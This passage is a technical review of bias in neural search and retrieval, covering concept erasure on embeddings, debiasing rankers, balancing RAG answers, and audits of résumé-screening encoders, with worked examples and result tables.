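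Suppose a passage about men scores 0.80 and a neutral one 0.76, each with an uncertainty of 0.05. Lowering the first score and raising the second by that amount gives 0.75 and 0.81, so the neutral passage moves ahead. If the neutral passage had scored 0.60, it would have stayed behind.

Reordering an ordinary ranker's results leaves the encoder unchanged, and engineers can adjust the reordering or switch it off for each query. Like the trained methods, it can demote useful passages about women. It is still a demanding baseline. To justify the extra training, a debiased ranker should give more relevant results than an ordinary ranker whose results have been reordered to be equally neutral. The papers on AdvBert, gendered negatives and ConGater compare their methods only with other rankers, not with reordered results, so they don't show whether the training is worthwhile.

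## Why debiased embeddings need not give fair rankings

Instead of training a fairer ranker, a search company could apply an eraser such as LEACE to the document vectors in its index and to each incoming query. This takes little compute and gives the embeddings linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess. But a search engine sorts documents by their dot product with a query, and that order can stay skewed even when linear probes fail to predict gender.

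### What projection does to a score gap

Let Δ be the embedding of a document's male version minus that of its female version. For a query q, the male version scores higher by q · Δ. Projection along a unit direction v replaces each document d with d − (d · v)v, so the gap becomes

q · [Δ − (v · Δ)v] = q · Δ − (q · v)(v · Δ).

Projecting v out of the documents reduces the gap by only (q · v)(v · Δ), which depends on both the query's component along v and how much the two versions differ along v. Projecting v out of the query too doesn't change the gap, because the documents no longer have a component along v.

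Suppose that v = (1, 0, 0), q = (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) and Δ = (0.6, 0.1, 0). The score gap starts at 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15, and the projection reduces it by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to 0.09. The distance between the two versions falls from 0.61 to 0.1, but 60% of the score gap remains because the query q has only a small component along v, the direction that the projection removed.

Fairness-sensitive queries mention no gender, so q · v is probably small for many of them, and projection then changes little. Projection can also widen a gap if the part it removes was offsetting the rest. For example, with q = (−0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.09.

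The gap disappears for every query only if Δ is parallel to v. An eraser fitted to counterfactual pairs can reduce the average Δ to zero, so the average gap across those pairs is zero for any query. Gendered words can still raise or lower an individual document's score, because the differences within pairs are not all parallel.

### A query does not adapt to the eraser

Holstege and colleagues proved that all projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions once a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation. In search, the query vector serves as the classifier's weights, but it is not refitted to the projected document vectors, so the choice of projection can change the ranking.

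In the earlier two-coordinate example, LEACE maps a document (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂) times (0.9, −0.1), and mean projection maps it to (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5). With an unchanged query of (1, 3), the document scores 0.6(x₁ − x₂) under LEACE and −(x₁ − x₂) under mean projection. The two methods therefore rank documents in opposite orders, even though they hide gender equally well from linear probes.

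If LEACE transforms the query as well, the score becomes −1.64(x₁ − x₂), and the two orders agree. The example is extreme because only one dimension is left after erasure, but it shows that with LEACE, unlike ordinary projection, an engineer has to decide whether to transform the queries too.

### What cosine similarity changes

Many search engines use cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths. The query's length doesn't change the order of the results because it affects every score equally, but the documents' lengths do. Projection shortens a document of length 1 and gender component d · v to √(1 − (d · v)²), and dividing by this length raises the scores of strongly gendered documents the most. A gender component of 0.6 in either direction multiplies the score by 1.25, while a component of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.005.

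Male and female versions of a document get the same boost if their gender components are equal and opposite, but a neutral version gets none. Projection followed by cosine similarity can therefore favour documents that mention gender over those that don't.

Rescaling can also undo linear guardedness. Suppose two texts about women have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and two texts about men both have (0, 1). Each group averages (0, 1), so gender is linearly guarded, and the query (0, 1) gives all four texts a score of 1. After each embedding is rescaled to length 1, the texts about women average (0, 0.71) and the texts about men still average (0, 1). The same query now ranks both texts about men above both texts about women.

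### Equal averages and the top of a list

Without rescaling, exact erasure gives both groups the same mean embedding and so the same average score for every query. But users usually look only at the first few results, which depend on the highest scores.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents about men and 10,000 about women. For some query, both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1.2 for men and 1.0 for women. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the men's share of scores above t is

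Q(t/1.2) / [Q(t/1.2) + Q(t)].

| Scores above | About men | About women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,023 | 1,587 | 56% |
| 2 | 478 | 228 | 68% |
| 3 | 62 | 13 | 82% |

About nine of the top ten documents would be about men. The bottom of the ranking would also be skewed toward men, which keeps the averages equal.

For a query q, the variance of a group's scores is qᵀΣq, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that group's embeddings. LEACE makes the group means equal but not these matrices, so a group with more varied texts could dominate both ends of some rankings. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that, after LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified gender from BERT embeddings of biographies with 98.6% accuracy. This shows that the groups still differ, but not that the variance of their scores differs for any particular query, so the skew in real rankings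 could be larger or smaller than in the example.

A perfect nonlinear eraser would give both groups the same distribution of scores. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, the top results for every query would then tend to be half women. But if only 15% of the surgeons are women, a search for surgeons could do this only by ranking some women who are not surgeons above some men who are. Hiding gender globally therefore conflicts with treating people with the same occupation alike, as He et al. proved for classifiers.

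### Erasing language from retrievers

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes gender from a text retriever's embeddings with INLP or LEACE and then measures the rankings. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed projection in dense retrievers as future work. The closest evidence comes from multilingual search, where researchers have removed information about a text's language from its embedding. Multilingual encoders tend to place texts in the same language close together, which gives Chinese documents an advantage in a Chinese search even when better ones exist in other languages.

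*A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) reports that removing language information from embeddings nearly doubled mean average precision (mAP), a measure of ranking quality, for encoders that aligned languages poorly. But the results for LEACE are mixed. *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* (2024), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, compares LEACE with their own method, LANCER, which fine-tunes the retriever with a penalty on the correlation between each embedding coordinate and each language label. The table gives mAP on two test collections, where higher scores are better.

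| Retriever | Collection | No erasure | LEACE | LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | LAReQA | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 |
| mContriever | LAReQA | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| LaBSE | LAReQA | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| mDPR | CLEF | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| mContriever | CLEF | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| LaBSE | CLEF | 24.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |

LAReQA has queries and documents in the same 11 languages, so a preference for the query's language can harm rankings a lot. CLEF has English queries and French, German and Italian documents, so no document shares the query's language. This probably explains why LEACE helped less on CLEF. LaBSE had little room to improve on either collection, perhaps because its training on translated sentences had already aligned the languages. LANCER improved all six scores, which suggests that it helps to let the encoder adapt while it learns to hide the attribute.

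LEACE helps most when comparing whole documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian et al., 2025) matched summaries of Swiss court cases with their counterparts in another language. For German and Italian, a large multilingual model ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. Erasers fitted to one collection also did not reduce performance on other retrieval benchmarks.

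Their explanation treats an embedding as the sum of a content part z and a language part c. In simplified form, the dot product of two texts is then

z₀ · z₁ + z₀ · c₁ + c₀ · z₁ + c₀ · c₁.

The last term raises the score of texts in the same language, and erasure removes it along with the two mixed terms. Fan and colleagues assume that content and language are uncorrelated, but note that if they are related, erasure can also distort the content part. They suggest that searches with short queries may benefit less from erasure than comparisons between documents, which might help explain the mixed results for LEACE in the table.

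Nonlinear methods can also be applied to embeddings that have already been computed. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a limited number of features from a large set. They then deleted the features that occur in almost every text in a given language. On a collection in ten languages, this raised NDCG over the top 20 results from 0.536 to 0.653. Removing the main directions of variation in the embeddings gave 0.539, but the comparison did not include LEACE or another method that targets language directly.

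*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where successful erasure had almost no effect on retrieval. In encoders that match images with captions, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from over 99% to near chance. But for languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Bengali, the share of searches with a correct first result changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

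Accuracy did improve, from 22.1% to 69.1%, when Han and colleagues replaced the summary vector for a Swahili caption with the one for its English translation, three layers before the end of the encoder. The problem was therefore how the encoder processed Swahili, not that the embedding revealed the language. A retriever that represents texts about one gender less accurately could have a similar problem, which erasing gender would not fix.

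### Why language is an easier case than gender

The score-gap formula helps explain these results if v is now a direction for language. In a mixed-language collection, (q · v)(v · Δ) is often large, because every query is in some language and two competing documents may be in different ones. If all the captions are in Swahili, they hardly differ along v, so removing v barely changes their order.

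A query about how to become a CEO differs from both cases. The competing documents may differ along a gender direction, but the query is not about men or women, so erasure may have little to remove. Gender also probably accounts for less of the variation in the embeddings than language does. Fan and colleagues found that LEACE improved search most when a single direction accounted for a large share of the variation in the original embeddings (a correlation of 0.79).

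The measures of success differ too. Reducing the preference for one language can improve both relevance and balance, because translations of a relevant document are also relevant. Gender is associated with occupation and other content that a search needs, so the assumption of uncorrelated parts fits poorly. The language experiments show that erasure can change rankings, but not how well it would work for gender.

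### Gender and relevance in the same attention heads

Chen and colleagues looked inside five bi-encoders from the BERT family, three with CLS pooling and two with mean pooling, to find where gender affects the retrieval score. They used the male, female and neutral versions of documents in Grep-BiasIR. Neutral versions tended to score highest, followed by male and then female versions.

They first used activation patching. For two versions of a document, this means running the encoder on both and saving its internal vectors. The encoder then processes the lower-scoring version again with one vector replaced by the corresponding vector from the other version. If the score rises towards that of the higher-scoring version, the replaced vector carries some of the difference. Chen and colleagues measured the effect as

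(s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²),

which keeps pairs with almost equal scores from having too much influence.

The gender signal was already present in the vectors for the gendered words before the first layer. A second method, path patching, traced which attention heads pass it to the final representation. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate attention patterns. In most of the models, the signal passed mainly through a few heads in the last two layers. These heads were the same whether the comparison was male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral. In MiniLM, the effects were weaker and spread across more heads.

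Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages generally reduced the score differences between gendered and neutral versions, but not for the pairs with the largest differences. In many of those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document with the word "partner" matches better than one with "boyfriend" or "girlfriend". The heads also attended more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry both gender and term-matching signals.

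A bi-encoder encodes a document separately from the query, so these heads can't compare the two texts directly. They more likely pick out words that show what the document is about, and "boyfriend" can be one of those words. If so, removing everything these heads contribute would also remove information needed to match the document to a query.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They computed the average difference between activations for two versions of the documents, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and tested it on 100 documents. The two places where they added it gave different results:

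- Changing the vectors of the gendered words before the first layer reduced the difference between male and female scores towards zero, whichever direction they steered.
- Changing the late attention heads moved the preference in a chosen direction, towards the female version at one extreme and towards the male version at the other.

Chen and colleagues point out that the first result may reflect noise rather than debiasing. Damaging the vector for "he" or "she" enough would make the two versions score alike, even if the added vector had nothing to do with gender. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

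Steering the late heads gives more control, but it may also disturb term matching. The experiments measured scores for individual documents, not the quality of complete rankings, so they don't show how much this steering would reduce the relevance of the rankings.

### Why a neutral retriever may not balance a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The answers can be unbalanced even if the retriever is perfectly balanced, because the language model has its own bias.

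Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* with questions whose answer could be a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The chatbot had to give one name. They scored each document or answer 1 if it concerned only women, −1 if it concerned only men and 0 if it concerned both or neither, then averaged the scores over 145 test questions. A second task scored political views the same way, with 1 for conservative and −1 for liberal.

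Kim and colleagues used GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters, to retrieve one document per question. To vary its bias, they fine-tuned it contrastively. For the gender task, they moved questions closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. For the political task, they favoured conservative documents over liberal ones. They varied the learning rate and the length of training, and either trained only the last few layers or averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. This gave 60 embedders per task, and they connected 20 from each task to six language models.

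The results roughly followed a straight line:

R = sE + L + ε.

R is the bias of the chatbot's answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model without retrieval. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the documents affect the answers, and ε covers other effects of adding a document, such as its quality. The answers are balanced when R = 0, which requires E = −(L + ε)/s. If the language model favours men, the retriever has to favour women for the answers to be balanced.

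The table shows results for gender. The original embedder had a bias of −0.25.

| Language model | Without retrieval | With original embedder | Embedder bias that balanced the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 |

For Llama 8B, a straight line through the last two columns has a slope of about 0.98 and gives R = −0.37 at E = 0. If every answer named one man or one woman, about 69% of the model's answers would still name men with a neutral embedder. To balance the answers, about 69% of the documents would have to be about women. A small embedder could therefore offset the bias of Llama 405B, a model several thousand times its size.

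The required embedder bias depends on the task and the language model. For political questions, it ranged from −0.22 for Gemma 27B to 0.53 for Mistral. Qwen 2 7B could not be balanced because it responded too little to the documents. Small changes in the balance of the document collection made little difference, but Kim and colleagues could find the right embedder only by testing it with a similar language model and similar questions.

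A reverse-biased embedder is also a poor choice for ordinary search, where people see the documents themselves. A company that used one index for both a search page and a chatbot might need a different query encoder for each, because a ranking that balances the chatbot's answers would look skewed on the search page.

### Amplifying a direction is not erasing it

Kim and colleagues tested whether their balanced systems still retrieved relevant documents on seven general search tasks. They measured NDCG@1, which considers only the first result. The original embedder scored 0.526, and the fine-tuned embedders chosen for gender scored between 0.519 and 0.528, so reversing the bias barely changed this score.

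They also tried changing the bias by projection, which lowered the score to between 0.380 and 0.419. This might look like evidence that erasing gender damages search, but the method did something different. It used the embedding p of the single word "female" and replaced each query q with

q + (α − 1)[(q · p)/‖p‖²]p.

An α of 0 removes the query's component along p, an α of 1 leaves the query unchanged, and larger values amplify the component. Kim and colleagues increased α to make queries favour documents about women, so the low scores come from amplification. The scores don't show the effect of erasure, which would remove a gender direction.

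The choice of direction may have made the damage worse. The embedding of one word contains more than gender, including any component it shares with all other texts, and amplifying that component makes different queries more alike. Using the difference between "female" and "male" instead would have cancelled much of the shared component, as the pairs in Sent-Debias do. Kim and colleagues also applied the projection to every query in the search tasks, but a company could apply it only to queries where gender balance matters, if it could identify them.

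### Reordering the retrieved documents

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) also aim for balanced answers in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but they leave the embedder unchanged. Their method, FARO, chooses which documents to show the language model and in what order. It requires a group label for each document, whereas a reverse-biased embedder needs no labels once built.

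The method extends the linear model to several documents:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b.

Eₚ is the average bias of the documents in position p, wₚ is that position's influence on the answers, and b covers the language model's own bias and other effects. To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of groups at each position and recorded the answers. FARO then gives document i in position p the adjusted score

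relevance − (μ/n)wₚaᵢ,

where n is the number of questions and aᵢ is 1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man. It tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose that n = 220, μ = −11 and wₚ = 0.5. A document about a man with a relevance of 0.84 then scores 0.815, and one about a woman with a relevance of 0.80 scores 0.825, so the document about the woman takes the position. If its relevance were 0.70, the document about the man would keep the position.

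The gender test had 220 questions about occupations, each with one man and one woman as possible answers, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophers. The table shows the bias of the answers before and after reordering. Relevance ranges from 0 (the worst possible selection from 20 candidates) to 1 (the best).

| Language model | Documents per question | Before | After | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
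| Llama | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral | 2 | −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

The bias shrank in every case, but with five documents it did not always reach the target. The relevance scores come from the embedder's own similarities rather than human judgements, so they can't be compared with the NDCG scores for fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the weights and tested the reordering on the same gender questions, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

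Unlike in the earlier experiment, the bias here came mainly from the retriever. Its gender bias was −0.80, partly because the collection contained more biographies of men. Without retrieval, Llama's bias was only −0.07, perhaps because it had to choose between two named people instead of generating a name. Making the documents roughly balanced could therefore remove most of the bias, whereas offsetting the bias of Kim and colleagues' language models took documents that favoured women.

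Refusals count as 0, which makes some of the scores look fairer than they are. With five documents, Gemma refused 53.6% of the questions before reordering. Its bias was −0.42 over all questions but about −0.90 over those it answered, which means it chose the man in about 95% of its answers.

FARO also balances only the total across all questions. A chatbot that named women in answer to every question about nurses and men in answer to every question about surgeons could get a perfect score if it named equal numbers of women and men. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their target does not guarantee that individual answers are fair. A company could set a separate target for each occupation, but it would need enough questions about each one to estimate the bias.

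## Retrieving people from résumés and biographies

When a recruiter searches résumés for an accountant, each result is a person who may or may not get an interview. The main concern is therefore which people the search finds, rather than whether the wording is neutral. Three measures capture different aspects of who is found.

### Selection rate, exposure and recall

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who reach the shortlist. Exposure also accounts for position, because recruiters give more attention to the top of a list. An applicant at rank r has an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + r), the same discount that NDCG uses, and a group's exposure is the average over its members. Recall is the share of a group's qualified applicants who reach the shortlist. The recall gap is the difference in recall between two groups, and it corresponds to the true-positive-rate gap in classification.

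Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply for a job, and 8 of the men and 4 of the women are qualified. The recruiter reads only six résumés, all from qualified people. The table compares two possible rankings of the résumés, with men's figures first.

| Order of the six résumés | Selection rate | Exposure | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men, then three women | 30% / 30% | 0.21 / 0.12 | 38% / 75% |
| Two women, then four men | 40% / 20% | 0.17 / 0.16 | 50% / 50% |

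The order that starts with three men has equal selection rates, but women get little more than half the exposure of men, and a qualified man is half as likely as a qualified woman to make the list. The order that starts with two women gives qualified men and women equal chances of making the list and nearly equal exposure, but selects men at twice the rate of women. That would fail the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that no group's selection rate should be below 80% of the highest group's. To equalise both selection rates and recall, a shortlist of six would have to give at least three places to unqualified people.

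### Wilson and Caliskan's name swaps

An audit can avoid the conflict between selection rate and recall by entering every résumé once for each group, so that the groups are equally qualified. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé and changed only the first name between versions. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American.

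Wilson and Caliskan tested the encoders E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on Mistral 7B, a text-generating model, so the encoders may share its biases. For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan took the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. With three encoders and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

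| Groups compared | First favoured | Second favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

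Black men did worst, losing to White men in every test. An audit of race alone or gender alone would have missed how far behind they were. The encoders' preferences didn't match the make-up of each occupation. For example, they favoured women's names for some engineering jobs, although only 15% of those engineers are women.

The gender results are hard to reconcile. Men's names did better overall, yet within each race women's names were favored in more tests than men's. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that intersectional bias is not simply the sum of racial and gender bias. But the reversal is surprising, because the overall groups consist of the same names as the race-specific groups. Some percentages in the first row also don't correspond to a whole number of tests out of 27.

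### Name frequency and résumé length

The racial result depends heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in a large text collection, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used White names of equal frequency, the encoders favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original result may therefore partly reflect a bias toward common names. Applicants with rare names are at a disadvantage either way, but the remedy may depend on whether the cause is race or name frequency.

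Neither set of names isolates race. Some of the first names are also ordinary words or places, such as "May", "Grant" and "Kenya", which inflates their counts. Wilson and Caliskan matched only the first names, and the full names differ far more in frequency. "John Williams" occurs 643,330 times in the collection and "Mohammad Williams" three times. "Mohammad" also suggests a religion.

The results also depended on résumé length. When the résumés contained only a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. Fewer tests favoured White names than before (62.9%), and more favoured Black names (33.3%). A name makes up a larger part of a short text, so results for brief online profiles could be quite different from those for full résumés.

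### A second look at the same data

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the 2024 data to measure how large the differences are, which a count of significant tests doesn't show. It divides the lower selection rate by the higher one among the top 50 candidates. For White and Black men ranked by GritLM, the ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of cases and below 0.666 in 21%.

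The 55% is not far above what chance would produce. If someone drew 50 people at random from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time, because it counts a skew in either direction. This comparison is rough, since copies of one résumé are not independent draws. Still, White men winning all 27 of the original tests is better evidence of bias than the ratio. Wilson and colleagues classify the knowledge behind their risk estimate as weak, because the simulation relies on strong assumptions about how companies screen résumés.

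### A partial replication with commercial encoders

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with two embedding models from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They too found uneven selection, but the favoured group depended on the encoder. White women were most often the top group with Cohere's model (48% of job postings) and White men with Mistral's (73%). The share of significant results rose with sample size, from an average of 3.7% when they tested each job posting separately to 30.7% when they pooled the postings for each occupation.

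They also measured exclusion, or how often a résumé in the top n drops out after a change. Swapping the name for one from another gender or race pushed 46% of résumés out of the top five on average. But swapping in another name from the same group had a very similar effect, and for Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73%. A résumé in the top five is also more likely to fall than to rise after any random change. High exclusion is therefore mainly a sign that the rankings are fragile.

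An effect that depends on the direction of the name change is better evidence of bias. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of résumés from the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. The other three models were more sensitive to changing women's names to men's.

Audits of chatbots give different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen language models that answer yes or no about an applicant. It reports that only GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and that it was also the only one to favour White names. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. The paper suggests that alignment training shifted these preferences. Encoders usually don't go through such training, so the results may not apply to them.

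Another chatbot audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), included résumés without names as a control, so it could measure the effect of having any name at all, which a comparison between two names can't detect. Some models gave lower scores to résumés with names, whichever group the names suggested, and others gave them higher scores.

### Recall gaps on synthetic résumés

To measure a recall gap, researchers need to know who is qualified, which hiring records rarely show. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) therefore uses FairCVdb, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 applicants. Each applicant has a short biography, numerical features such as education and experience, and three suitability scores: one unbiased, one biased by gender and one biased by ethnicity. The study does not use the ethnicity-biased score.

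The tests covered nine encoders: fastText, GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet, two Sentence Transformers models and two OpenAI models. A classifier predicted gender from the original biographies with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. With names, pronouns and titles removed, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%. The classifier also used numerical features, so the biographies may not account for all of this accuracy. Averaged word vectors revealed nearly as much about gender as the newer encoders did, which suggests that much of the remaining signal lies in the choice of individual words.

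Lighvan and Houthuys then trained a small network on top of each encoder to predict the gender-biased score, as an employer with biased records might. In some runs they added gradient reversal to keep the network from using gender, without changing the encoder. They compared the network's top 100 applicants with the top 100 by the unbiased score. The table averages their results over the nine encoders. The ratio is the number of women in the network's top 100 divided by the number of men, or men divided by women if that is smaller.

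| Biographies | Gradient reversal | Ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the recall gap for every encoder, but scrubbing alone narrowed it more for almost all of them. Adding gradient reversal after scrubbing narrowed the gap for five encoders and widened it for four. For OpenAI's smaller model, the gap widened from 9 to 25 points, even though average recall rose from 73% to 79%. Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but not replace it.

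The recall figures imply that the best 100 applicants were 49 men and 51 women. Each person changes a group's recall by about two points, so small differences between encoders mean little. The large gap with the original biographies is much more convincing. With GloVe, the network found 48 of the 49 men but only 18 of the 51 women.

### Testing relevance and fairness together

The name-swap audits did not grade how well each applicant fits each job, so an encoder could do well on them even if it ranked everyone equally badly. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection that tests both ranking quality and fairness. The researchers work at Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and based the collection on patterns in 660,000 real profiles. A language model wrote 4,019 profiles,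 200 project briefs and 200 short queries, and a second model graded every profile against every brief and query. On a sample of 80 pairs, the second model's grades agreed with those of three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The collection also contains 669 twins, which are copies of profiles with the grammatical gender changed. In French, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée". The test ranks the two versions separately against the same competitors and reports three measures:

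- IoU@10 is the number of cases in which both versions reach the top ten, divided by the number in which at least one does. A value of 1 means that gender never decides who gets in.
- Rank shift is the average number of positions between the two versions.
- Rank-biserial correlation runs from −1, if every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, if every shift favours the feminine one.

The table gives results for project briefs. NDCG covers the whole collection, and the other columns are for French.

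| Encoder | NDCG@10 | IoU@10 | Correlation | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.82 | 198 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 152 |
| E5-Base | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |

Arctic Embed v2 had the best relevance and almost no preference for either gender, so relevance and gender balance need not conflict. It was still unstable, since in about a quarter of the French cases only one of the masculine and feminine versions reached the top ten. E5-Base nearly always favoured the masculine version. Spanish and German gave broadly similar results. Most large rank shifts happened far below the positions a recruiter would read.

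In English and Dutch, IoU@10 was 1 for every encoder and the average shift was less than one position. This doesn't contradict the name-swap studies, because the English twins differ only in a few pronouns and have no names. The top-ten results also rest on only about 70 cases per language for each encoder, if profiles with twins reach the top ten as often as other profiles do. Jouanneau and colleagues leave exposure for future work, and warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is fair.

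### From simulations to deployed hiring systems

Swapping only the name on a résumé shows whether the name affects an encoder's ranking. This test is enough to reject an encoder or compare two before use, but it is weaker evidence about a company's hiring system, which may hide names, filter by keyword or reorder the results with another model. Outside researchers often can't check for these steps because vendors' systems are proprietary, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

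A system that deletes names would pass any name-swap test but could still respond to a women's college or word choice. When Seshadri and colleagues added clubs and awards that matched each name, changing a White applicant to a Black one excluded 16 percentage points more résumés than changing the name alone. Changing a Black applicant to a White one added only 3 points. However, a language model invented these details, and real applicants may not list such obvious ones. Audits of real biographies, such as Yadav's, include natural cues but can't separate the effects of gender from those of differences in experience.

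Synthetic profiles have a similar weakness. Those in the Malt collection have a vocabulary of 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 for real profiles. Training an encoder on them gave 80% of the NDCG improvement that real data gave, so they are useful for testing relevance. Nobody has similarly checked whether fairness results on synthetic profiles predict what happens to real applicants.

The simulations also stop before anyone makes a decision. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that Wilson and Caliskan did not observe how recruiters interpret or rely on the rankings. A recruiter might correct a skewed list, but people tend to trust automated recommendations as objective. An employer could measure selection rates and exposure from its own records if it knew applicants' demographic groups. To measure a recall gap, it would also need a judgement of who was qualified,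 made independently of the process being tested.
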